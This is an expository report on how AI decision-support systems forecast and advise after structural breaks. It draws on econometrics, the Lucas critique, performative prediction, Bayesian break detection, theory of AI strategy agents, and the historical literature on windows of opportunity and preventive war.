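# AI decision support when precedent fails: structural breaks, windows of opportunity and the advice to press an advantage

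## Base rates, structural breaks and windows of opportunity

Decision support is software that gives forecasts, options or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Banks use it to judge loan applicants, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and military headquarters to compare plans. Systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) learn patterns from past cases and apply them to the present one. This works well as long as the present resembles the past. A war, a pandemic or a financial crash can end that resemblance, sometimes just when one side has a brief chance to gain by acting fast.

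Many of the examples are military systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines such a system as one that gathers data of all kinds into a shared store, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, and connects to older systems. For a senior commander, it might flag unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and suggest ways to deter it. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for one such system, Maven Smart System. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) objects that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that presents commanders with ranked courses of action.

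Forecasting and advising are different jobs. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) classify generating courses of action as planning and estimating their chances of success as prediction. They note that vendors' tools regularly do both.

### From past cases to a recommendation

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a parole score that the sociologist Ernest Burgess developed in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the points. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable points, one committed another crime. Of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Each of these rates is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among past cases judged similar to the present one. Those past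 cases are the reference class. A new prisoner with four points belongs with the low scorers, so his forecast chance of committing another crime is 19 in 25, or 76%.

To get from 76% to "keep him in prison", someone has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the man reoffends, C the harm of releasing a man who does, and D the harm of holding a man who would not have. Detention has the lower expected harm when pC > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(C + D). A board that thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless detention will hold everyone above 20%, while a board that thinks them equally bad will hold only those above 50%. Given the same 30% forecast, the first board would hold a prisoner and the second would release him.

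A model can forecast well and still make poor decisions. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI models give probabilities for all 104 matches and place a virtual $100 bet on each. The models differed in the quality of their decisions even where their predictions did not.

Those four were large language models (LLMs), programs trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. An LLM's base rates are implicit in what people have written, and people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, yet the news mentions plane crashes far more, as *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) points out. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this "reporting bias" may explain why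 models of that period had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome certain kinds of the bias. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested that year's models on population statistics, using ten datasets on matters such as US drug use by age and diabetes by state, and the models did poorly overall.

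Developers work around the problem by making the base rate explicit. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tells the model to look for comparison classes first and base its initial estimate on how often such events occur. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the user should have the model state a probability in its answer, because the probabilities with which it generates words describe text rather than the world.

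Forecasting systems also search for current facts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, describes how a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that the United States will halve its rate of respiratory infections by 2040. Within five minutes, the system gathered 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7%. Its explanation cited a track record of fifty years of failed vaccine efforts and listed the hurdles that the present plan would have to clear one after another. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%.

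If the user then asks an LLM what to do, usually nobody writes down C and D. The weights on the possible mistakes come from the prompt, the training text and later tuning, and are as implicit as the base rates.

### Why base rates usually beat intuition

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, separates what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what they know about the outcomes of similar cases. People rely heavily on the details of the case, even when these are scanty and unreliable. An editor who thinks a manuscript is better than 95% of others will tend to predict sales in the top 5%. Because sales are hard to predict, a better estimate lies between that figure and the average for books of the same type. The weaker the link between impressions and sales, the closer the estimate should be to the average. People make the same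 mistake when they plan projects. Writers and engineers list the steps and add up the time instead of asking how long such projects usually take.

Choosing the reference class still takes judgment. The class for a new novel could be the author's earlier books, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. A broad class gives a more stable base rate but includes less similar cases, while a narrow class may be too small to include an outcome like the one about to happen.

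The evidence for simple counting is old and unusually consistent. Burgess compared his score with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men. For men predicted unlikely to violate parole, the psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of the time, and the score about 86%. For those expected to violate it, the psychiatrists were right about 30% and 51% of the time, and the score about 51%. The score also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found formal rules about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Recht reports that, across the 136 predictions it covered, the rule was clearly more accurate in 46%, roughly as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%.

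Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how people score forecasts. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between a stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the event occurs in a fraction q of the cases that look alike on the available data, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. A forecaster who sees only those data therefore gets the best average score by stating the base rate. Such forecasts are also well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen.

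The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book opened this debate, raised the standard objection to relying on base rates himself. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Any human would drop the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, but answered that one must count how often they are right when they say "this one is different", and ignore them where the table is right more often. An adviser who drops the base rate whenever a case feels special gives up a measured advantage.

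AI systems are well placed to exploit that advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that by May AI had matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on questions drawn from data series. Looking up base rates provides much of the answer to such questions. Prediction-market questions more often concern novel events, and it was only in the July results that one system moved ahead of the median superforecaster on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in the comparison date from 2024.

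### Structural breaks and other shifts

All of this assumes that new cases will resemble the ones already counted. Recht says they often do not. He notes that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly, and that some medical risk scores become ineffective within years but stay in use for decades. If the new cases are completely unlike the old ones, he adds, neither the clinician nor the actuary has a good way to predict them.

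A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, after which old regularities no longer hold. It separates two regimes, each a period with its own regularities. Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, distribution shift, for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) formally defines it as any change in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y. How much harm a shift does depends on which part of that distribution has changed.

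Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the relation between picture and label is the same, but the program was trained only on photographs.

Outcomes can become more or less common while the signs of each stay the same. Disease is the usual example, because illness causes the symptoms. Suppose 80% of infected people cough and 10% of uninfected people do. When 1% of the population is infected, a coughing patient has about a 7% chance of being infected. When 20% is infected, the chance is 67%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) lists this kind of change as prior probability shift. A clinic that learns the new infection rate can correct its forecasts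 with a simple calculation.

No such repair exists when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, which researchers call concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. Applicants may submit the same forms with the same incomes, but a different share of them will repay. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest shift for any method that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation. Concept shift is also hard to notice. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, has a fair chance of catching the cartoons, but a loan form that looks like thousands of earlier ones has no unusual feature for it to detect.

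Real breaks tend to mix the three. Probasco and colleagues mention the models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, even the old regime may be poorly known. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that combat data are scarce to begin with.

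A surprising event is weak evidence of a break. Glotz's broken leg is a rare event within a known regime, and his 90% attendance rate returns once the leg heals. If the town's only cinema closes, the change is permanent. Someone who has only the attendance record can't tell these cases apart on the first Friday he misses. Suppose an event has a 1% chance under the old regime and a 30% chance under a new one, and an analyst initially puts the chance of a regime change at 2%. After one such event, the probability of a new regime is about 38%, so the old one is still more likely. After a second, independent event, it is about 95%. An analyst who announces a break at the first shock will therefore often discard a base rate that still holds. Waiting for certainty, however, means continuing to use an outdated rate after the regime has changed.

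### Openings to strike and openings to settle

A window of opportunity is a period in which an action, whether an attack or a settlement, is more likely to succeed than it will be later. A structural break can open one by changing the relative strength of the parties.

*Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera's lecture notes from a 2018 MIT course, describes how a window of opportunity can lead to war. The leaders of a state that is losing ground to a rival conclude that war is better now than later, and if they expect a war anyway, they have a reason to start it. Diplomacy also suffers, because they are in a hurry and discount the promises of a rival that will soon be strong enough to break them. Van Evera judges that leaders often perceive such windows but that real ones are rare.

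*Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000) gives the classic account of when settlements become possible. Serious negotiation can begin when both sides believe they are in a painful stalemate that they cannot escape by escalating, and both see a possible negotiated way out. Here too, the parties' perceptions are decisive. In southern Angola, bloody clashes between November 1987 and mid-1988 ended in a draw. The American mediator Chester Crocker, who had failed for years to get an agreement, then obtained one on the withdrawal of Cuban and South African troops. Such a moment can be brief, and it often ends sooner if it is not used, as the parties lose faith in talks or regain hope of winning.

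Zartman also describes the ripe moment as the point where the stronger side begins to weaken and the weaker side gains strength. The stronger side is then in nearly the same position as Van Evera's declining state. The same shift in power can look like its last chance to win or its best chance to settle, and an adviser who mentions only one of these has already made part of the decision for it.

Pressing an advantage means using a temporary superiority to gain more, instead of holding, waiting or settling. It overlaps with escalation, which means moving to a more forceful level of conflict, but either can happen without the other. For example, a government that raises its demands in negotiations after a victory presses its advantage without escalating, while a losing army may escalate with no advantage to press.

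### Two questions and the evidence that bears on them

When a shock overturns precedent, a system's forecasts may fail or its advice may lean towards pressing an advantage, and either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a system correctly puts the chance of a successful attack at 70%, where success would gain one unit and failure would lose five. The attack loses 0.8 units on average, so recommending it would be bad advice even though the forecast is accurate. A single recommendation to attack doesn't reveal a lean, since attacking is sometimes right. A system that leans towards pressing an advantage would recommend taking an opening to attack but not an equally good opening to settle, whereas one that simply favours action would recommend taking both.

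Theory can show which errors a given kind of structural break must produce, but not how common such breaks are. The historical record shows what leaders did when they believed a window was closing, but the cases are few and there is no control group. Experimenters can measure forecast failure directly by keeping certain events out of a model's training data. They can also isolate a bias in the advice by posing a single decision and varying only whether the window is closing. Wargames add an opponent who responds over many turns, but give researchers somewhat less control.

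Live forecasting tests models on real events that happen after their training data end. Older events are a poor substitute because their outcomes may be in the training data, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that instructing a model to forget does not reproduce real ignorance. Records of deployed systems show the harm a failure caused, but usually the failure has several causes that are hard to separate. Tests of detectors measure whether software can flag a change early enough to be useful, and studies of people measure whether a warning changes what the person in charge does.

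## Theory: why forecasts fail after a break

Economists developed much of this theory, partly because their models kept failing to predict recessions. Forecasters had traditionally assumed that their model described the economy correctly and that the economy's structure would stay the same. In two books of the late 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry dropped both assumptions and examined which one, when false, makes forecasts fail. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) restates and extends their answer. If the economy's structure stays the same, a wrong model does little harm to forecasts. Leaving out an important variable makes them less precise, but their errors still average out to zero. Systematic failure comes mainly from a shift in the long-run mean, the level to which a series tends to return after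 a disturbance. When that level shifts, even a model that described the past perfectly makes systematic errors.

### When the long-run mean moves

Suppose the weekly price of a fuel follows y(t+1) = m + 0.5(y(t) − m), plus a random shock. The long-run mean is m, and half of any gap between the price and m closes each week. The price stands at 10, its long-run mean, when a war closes a pipeline and m jumps to 20. The table leaves out the random shocks and compares the price with three forecasts, each made one week ahead.

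| Week after the break | Price | Old model | Last price repeated | Old model plus its last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 17.5 | 18.75 |

The old model still has m = 10, so its forecast is 5 too low every week, even though it takes in the latest price. Repeating the last price gives errors of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 over the first three weeks. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) derive the general rule in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*. If a fraction r of any gap between the price and its mean survives from one period to the next, the average error of an unrevised model h periods ahead is (1 − r^h) times the shift in the mean. In this example, the average error is 5 for one week ahead, 7.5 for two and 8.75 for three.

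The old model also gets the direction wrong. In week 1, with the price at 15, it forecasts a fall to 12.5 the next week and 11.25 the week after, on the way back to 10, while the real price is rising toward 20. Hendry shows the same pattern in a standard model of US output, which kept forecasting increases while output fell sharply in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

Other changes do less harm. If gaps started to close more slowly but m stayed at 10, the old model's errors would get larger but still average zero. However, a change in speed can also move the mean. The fuel equation can be rewritten as y(t+1) = 5 + 0.5y(t), where the mean is no longer a separate term. If 0.5 becomes 0.75 and the 5 stays the same, the long-run mean doubles from 10 to 20.

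Hendry separates such shifts from two milder kinds of surprise: ordinary variation, like the spin of a roulette wheel, and an extreme draw from a distribution in which extremes are rare. During the financial crisis, investment managers complained of several successive events that lay many standard deviations from the average. Independent draws very rarely produce such a run on the same side of the average, but a shift in the mean routinely does, because people are still measuring new outcomes against the old average. A run of errors in the same direction is therefore better evidence of a break than a single huge error, and some of the detection algorithms discussed later look for such runs.

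### What protection costs

The last column of the table shows a simple repair called intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds last week's error to this week's forecast. In the example, this removes the whole error from the second week on. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008) point out in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* that the correction also doubles the variance of the errors, because it carries each week's random shock into the next forecast. Repeating the last price raises the variance less in this example, by a third in calm times.

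Whether the correction is worth making depends on how common breaks are. Suppose the random shocks have a standard deviation of 1. The correction then adds 1 to the average squared error in every calm week and subtracts about 24 in every week in which the old model would have been 5 too low. It reduces the error overall if more than about one week in 25 is of the second kind. As in the problem of Professor Glotz's broken leg, the correction makes the forecast worse after a one-off event. If the price jumps by 5 because of a single storm, the corrected forecast for the following week will be 5 too high.

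Retraining a model on new data can hide a break instead of repairing the model. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry study British demand for money around 1984, when a change in the law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. People began to hold far more money than models fitted to earlier data had forecast. When the economists refitted their model to data from both sides of the change, it tracked the figures better, but the estimated speed at which money demand returns to its long-run relation halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 a quarter. The adjustment had not actually slowed. The estimate fell because the refitted model blended two regimes into a relation that described neither.

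A model that describes the past better does not necessarily forecast better. Castle, Doornik and Hendry fitted a very simple model to monthly British output for 2019 and 2020, including the lockdowns. It described those two years very poorly but forecast the next 18 months well. A version with added terms for the lockdown months fitted the past closely but forecast badly. Because the simple model could not account for the collapse, its forecasts stayed close to the last value, which is a good policy after a break. Two years of data is a small sample, but the result agrees with the algebra.

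These results concern equations with an explicit mean. An LLM has no such number to inspect, so it takes experiments to find out whether its forecasts drift back towards the old regime in the same way.

### When people react to the policy

In the fuel example a war moved the mean. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect a shift exactly when someone acts on a model's advice. The relations in an economic model sum up people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, so do their decisions, and the relations estimated under the old policy no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

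His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own goods rise before they know whether all prices are rising, so they produce more in case the rise is theirs alone. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output half a point above trend. In years with 4% inflation, output is one point above trend, and an economist who plots the data finds a dependable relation. The government then aims for 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, output returns to trend, but the old equation still forecasts an extra point. The policy has shifted the mean, and if inflation also becomes more erratic, sellers learn to give price rises less weight and increase output less in response.

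Lucas praised the short-term forecasting record of the models of his day and noted that forecasters maintained it by intercept correction. He argued, however, that this success is no evidence that a model can compare policies. Likewise, a decision-support system may predict very accurately how a rival navy responds to routine patrols, but that accuracy is no evidence that it can predict how the navy would respond to a blockade.

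Lucas's argument proves that relations can change with policy, but not by how much. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, treated the critique as a hypothesis to test and remarked that economists had put relatively little effort into testing its practical importance. Lucas also argued that people's responses become more predictable when a government follows a stable rule that everyone understands, so policy makers who want to forecast how the public will respond must take it into their confidence. That option is open to a central bank but not to a general planning an attack.

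### When the opponent knows what others expect

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even if nobody changes a policy. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause activity that invalidated it. Traffic forecasts can fail this way because drivers avoid roads that are predicted to be full. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who rearrange their finances to suit a credit model until the model stops working.

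Later economists replied that a forecaster can, in principle, look for a prediction that remains true after people react to it. Suppose 80% of drivers would take a bridge without a forecast, and every ten percentage points of predicted use deters six percentage points of drivers. If the forecast is 80%, only 32% take the bridge, but if the forecast is 50%, 50% take it and the forecast is correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) develops methods for finding predictors that influence social outcomes and still predict them rigorously.

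An enemy, unlike a driver, wants the forecast to be useless. Suppose an attacker can use a northern or a southern pass and knows that the defender will put its reserves at whichever pass is forecast as more likely. The attacker will go south if the forecast probability for the north is above 50%, and north if it is below 50%. Only a forecast of 50% can be well calibrated, and only if the attacker chooses at random, but that forecast would not help the defender place its reserves.

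More often the opponent never sees the forecast but knows what its own past behaviour has led others to expect. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should use a means of surprise, such as a double agent or a cracked code, that it may lose by using. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, apply the model to secret weaknesses in computer systems and illustrate it with a die. Each period, a roll from 1 to 6 sets the stakes, and the owner uses the resource only if the stakes reach a threshold. Let q be the chance that they do, G the average stakes when they do, S the chance that the resource survives being used, P the chance that it survives a period without use, and w the value today of a payoff of one next period. The resource is then worth

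V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Suppose a trick works only once (S = 0) and never goes stale (P = 1), and w = 0.9. Using it immediately is worth 3.5 on average. The owner's best policy is to wait for a 5 or a 6, which is worth about 4.6. If the six payoffs are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, as in a world where a few crises matter far more than the rest, the owner should wait for the 32.

An analyst who has watched this opponent only through a series of low rolls has seen no deception. The base rate of deception in that record is zero, and a forecast based on it fails at the first roll that matters. The opponent has followed one rule throughout, so no structural break has occurred, but the reference class left out the cases in which that rule produces a surprise. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. A long record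 of refusing to negotiate can mislead in the same way if a government is hiding its readiness to settle until the terms are good enough.

### How quickly to accept a break

These arguments give reasons to doubt a record, but a single surprise is seldom enough to establish that a break has occurred, as the earlier example of a rare event showed. That example used Bayes' rule, which requires both the probability of a break before the new evidence and how many times more likely that evidence is after a break than without one.

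Suppose the initial chance of a break is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is 20 times more likely after a break than without one raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A second independent item of the same strength raises them to 400 to 99, or about 80%.

The items of evidence must be independent. If two intelligence reports both rest on one intercepted cable, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 17%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If that were 5% instead of 1%, a single item would bring the probability to 51%. The starting probability is the base rate of breaks, and it must be stated per unit of time, because a 1% chance each month adds up to about 11% over a year.

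The factor of 20 is the easier number to get wrong. An analyst who thinks up the new regime after seeing the evidence can always describe one that makes the evidence likely. A sounder estimate starts from how often similar evidence appeared in periods when nothing changed. Hendry's account raises a deeper difficulty, because the worst shifts in it have unknown size, direction and timing. The rule needs some description of the new regime before it can compare it with the old one, and it will never raise the probability of a regime that the analyst has left out.

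### From the forecast to the advice

Even a modest doubt can change what someone should do. For example, a commander might have to choose between pressing an advantage and holding. Pressing gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, while holding gains and loses nothing. If the chance of success is p, pressing has an expected value of 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30, so it is better than holding only if p is above 75%.

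In past cases like this one, pressing succeeded 80% of the time. At that rate, its expected value is +2. Then a single piece of evidence puts the chance of a new regime at 17%. If pressing would succeed only 40% of the time in that regime, the overall chance of success is 0.83 × 80% + 0.17 × 40%, or about 73%, and the expected value drops to about −0.7. The forecast has moved by only seven points and the old regime is still much more likely, but the right advice has changed from press to hold. The advice changes once the chance of a new regime passes 12.5%.

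A large forecast error, however, may not change the decision. In the second week after the pipeline closed, the old model forecast a fuel price of 12.5 instead of 17.5. A buyer who needs the fuel at any price below 25 should buy in either case. The error matters only if it moves the forecast across the point at which the decision changes, and an accuracy score averaged over many cases does not measure that.

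The same arithmetic applies to an opening for peace. Suppose a ceasefire would be worth 30 if it held and −10 if the other side broke it. Past ceasefires with this enemy held 20% of the time, so accepting is worth −2. If there is a 17% chance that conditions have changed and a ceasefire would now hold 60% of the time, accepting is worth about +0.7. A system that ignored the possible break would recommend the attack and refuse the ceasefire. With a different record, it could just as easily advise against a good attack or accept a bad ceasefire. Ignoring breaks favours whatever worked in the past, so an adviser that leans towards pressing an advantage regardless of the record must have another source of bias.

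The commander may also be able to wait for more evidence. Suppose a further sign of a break would appear within a week in 60% of cases if the regime has changed, and in 3% if it has not. If no sign appears, the chance of a new regime falls to about 8% and pressing is worth about +0.8. There is about an 87% chance that no sign will appear, so the plan to wait a week and press only if none does is worth about +0.7 today, provided the opening lasts. If the opening has an even chance of closing during that week, waiting is still worth more than pressing now or giving up.

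A closing window alone is therefore no reason to take a bet that loses on average. It becomes one if holding also leads to a loss, for example because a rival will soon be stronger and cannot credibly promise restraint. If that loss were above 0.7, pressing at once would be better than holding indefinitely. Much of the dispute over real windows concerns the size of this loss, which is harder to estimate than the chance that an attack succeeds.

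### AI agents that settle on what works

A system can also fail to discover that another plan would work better. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall (2026) model a market in which every firm hands its whole strategy to its own AI agent. They know of no current system that does this whole job, and they deliberately make the agents strong. Each agent has a catalogue that may contain trillions of business models, a list of the outcomes it can record, and a set of theories about which plans lead to which outcomes. It gives every theory some initial weight, and one of the theories is true. Each period, the agent picks the plan with the highest expected value over a fixed number of periods, the firm carries it out, and the agent updates its beliefs based on the result, without ever observing what a different plan would have earned.

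Under these assumptions, the market almost surely reaches what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, within a small margin of error. Agents predict the results of their own plans almost perfectly and choose the best plan given their beliefs, but their beliefs about plans they have not tried can remain wrong forever.

A small example shows how. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both produce 22.5 units, each earns about 1,013. Either could earn 1,125 by moving to 30 units while its rival stayed put. At the start, though, each agent expects about 837 from the smaller output and 778 from the larger one. It picks the smaller, sees good results, and grows more confident. It never tests the figure of 778. The two firms end up sharing a monopoly profit without any agreement or threat, and their customers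 pay 55 instead of the 40 that ordinary competition between two such firms would bring. (These figures leave out the random noise that the full example adds to prices.)

Such a market may not look stagnant, because a business model can include research and a steady flow of new products. An outsider might therefore not notice that the firms had stopped trying new strategies. The outsider could not detect the problem from the agents' forecasts either, since the agents are well calibrated about everything they do. Lucas's warning also applies, because accuracy under the present policy is no evidence about the alternatives.

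A manager can break the lock-in by adding a business model that the agent's catalogue did not contain. The agents then start learning again and may settle on something better. Neshenko and Ryall work out when a manager would bother. Let η be the chance that a search for a new model succeeds, s the saving it would bring each period, and ω the chance that the market returns to its comfortable state afterwards instead of falling into fierce competition. Let d be the number of periods that the agents need to relearn, δ the value today of one unit of profit next period, K the cost of the search, φ the expected cost of disruption and retaliation by rivals, and V the value of carrying on as before. The search pays if

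ηδ^d(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δ^d)V.

The last term is the profit that the firm gives up while the agents relearn. It is larger in good times, which is how they produce lock-in. With η = 0.5, δ = 0.9, d = 2, ω = 0.8, s = 10 and K + φ = 5, the left side is 24.3. The right side is 14.5 if the present arrangement is worth 100, so the manager should search, but 52.5 if it is worth 500, so the manager should keep it. Searching is never worthwhile if fierce competition is at least as likely as a return to comfort, and it is more readily worthwhile for patient firms with cheap capital.

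The formula probably understates the effect. Neshenko and Ryall describe the bad outcome as competition that drives profits towards zero, but the formula deducts only an amount equal to the hoped-for savings, which is 100 in this example. A firm with 500 to lose therefore has more reason for caution than the formula reflects.

Neshenko and Ryall base the human's role on the assumption that people can sense that their picture of a situation is incomplete and search for what is missing, and that present AI cannot. The research they cite for this gap dates from 2024 or earlier, which is old for claims about what AI can't do, and they leave open whether the gap will last. The mathematics requires only that the manager know of an option that the agent lacks, and another AI system with different information could presumably supply one too. They advise holding separate reviews of the catalogue itself,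 prompted by persistent forecast errors or an obvious shock.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* is a theoretical paper with no data from real firms. In its basic model, managers carry out every recommendation, and new companies that might disrupt the market appear only in the discussion. Its largest omission for this report's question is structural breaks. The proof assumes that the same plans always lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The agents can encounter outcomes they had no label for, but the process that generates those outcomes never changes.

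The two-firm example suggests what a break might do. Its agents learn by counting how often they see each price. Suppose they have spent 1,000 periods in a market where the price is 55 nine times out of ten, and demand then collapses so that the same output sells for 25 nine times out of ten. After another 100 periods, they would still put the chance of a price of 25 at only about 10%. They would also have learned nothing about the plans they had never tried, one of which might now be the best. In a conflict, an agent like this would be more likely to miss an opening to attack or settle than to rush into one.

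## Historical studies: do states act on windows of opportunity?

A closing window justifies a risky attack only if holding back also leads to a loss. Political scientists have explained how such a loss could arise, and since the 1980s they have argued about how often the prospect of it drives governments to war.

### Why a rival's promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and property, so some agreement would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that no court can enforce such an agreement, so a state that is growing stronger may offer generous terms today and withdraw them once it no longer fears a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition under which bargaining breaks down for this reason.

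Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war over it would cost each of them 15. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, but only a 40% chance once its rival has rearmed. Fighting now is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to the declining state and 30 − 15 = 15 to the rival, so both would prefer any lasting division that gave the declining state between 55 and 85. The rival might well promise it 60. But after the rearmament, a war would be worth only 40 − 15 = 25 to the declining state, so the rival could cut that state's share to 25 without provoking one. If the declining state expects that, it attacks now, because fighting is worth 55 and waiting is worth only 25.

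Attacking can be the better choice even if the state isn't certain the rival will betray it. If the rival promised 75 and had a 60% chance of keeping its word, waiting would have an expected value of 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 25 = 55, the same as fighting. Below 60%, attacking has the higher expected value.

The rival could offer compensation in advance, but it can hand over at most what the territory yields before the balance shifts. If that is 10 of the 100, waiting is worth 10 plus a quarter of the remaining 90, or 32.5. Waiting would be as good as fighting only if the advance reached 40. Only a slow shift, not a sudden one, leaves time for a transfer that large.

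Under Powell's condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus and the shift are both 30. Leaving advance payments aside, peace is just possible, provided the rival gives up everything it saves by avoiding war. If the declining state's chance of winning were to fall to 35%, no credible offer would prevent war. Powell shows that the same condition covers surprise attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a government that negotiates instead gives that advantage to its enemy, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

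In this model, both governments know the odds, the costs and the timetable for rearmament, and they fight anyway. Perfect forecasts would therefore not prevent the war, though an outside guarantee or slower rearmament might.

Real governments have to guess at all these numbers. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy says they must judge how fast their state is declining, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely they are to win now at an acceptable cost. In the example, if the present chance of winning were 40% instead of 70%, there would be no window and the attack would gain nothing. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that economic growth very rarely produces shifts large and rapid enough to fit the theory.

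### Lebow, Van Evera and the wars they count

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow was sceptical that states act on such windows. Levy objects that Lebow's comparison deals more with states that had a favourable balance of power than with states that expected to lose one. In the model, only the second kind has a reason to hurry.

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera replies to the sceptics with a long list of wars and three closer studies. The list runs from Sparta's fear of Athens to the American attack on Iraq in 1991, and Van Evera finds it plausible that about ten of these wars would not have started without a window, real or imagined. The closer studies use stricter criteria. If windows matter, we would expect a government to conceal its aims while it is gaining strength and become aggressive when its strength peaks. We would also expect its officials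 to give the window as their reason, and those who see a larger window to want tougher policies.

Japan in 1941 fits the pattern of a state acting before its window closes. American shipbuilding was about to wipe out Japan's naval lead in the Pacific, and after the American oil embargo of July, Japan had fuel for two years at most. The navy's chief of staff argued in September that Japan had a chance of winning now but was growing weaker. The sense of a deadline also made leaders deliberate less carefully. In October the army's chief of staff refused to spend four or five days on further study, and the top policy group seems never to have seriously examined whether Japan could defeat the United States, which had ten times its industrial power.

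Hitler's ideology called for expansion to the east, yet Germany attacked France and the Low Countries before the Soviet Union. Van Evera attributes this order to windows of opportunity. Britain and France together outspent Germany on arms by about six to one in 1930, but by 1937 and 1938 Germany was outspending them by about two to one. Hitler told his generals that the advantage would not last.

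The third case, the United States between 1950 and 1954, ended without a war. Defence spending more than tripled, which gave the country a lead over the Soviet Union that officials expected to be temporary. Policy toughened from Berlin to Indochina, and in 1953 President Eisenhower wondered aloud whether the government had a duty to start a war at the most favourable moment. Van Evera counts the absence of war as a failed prediction and concludes that a window of moderate size can prompt a government to risk war but not to attack. American leaders expected the lead to fade into parity, which they could accept, and they thought a war would do great harm.

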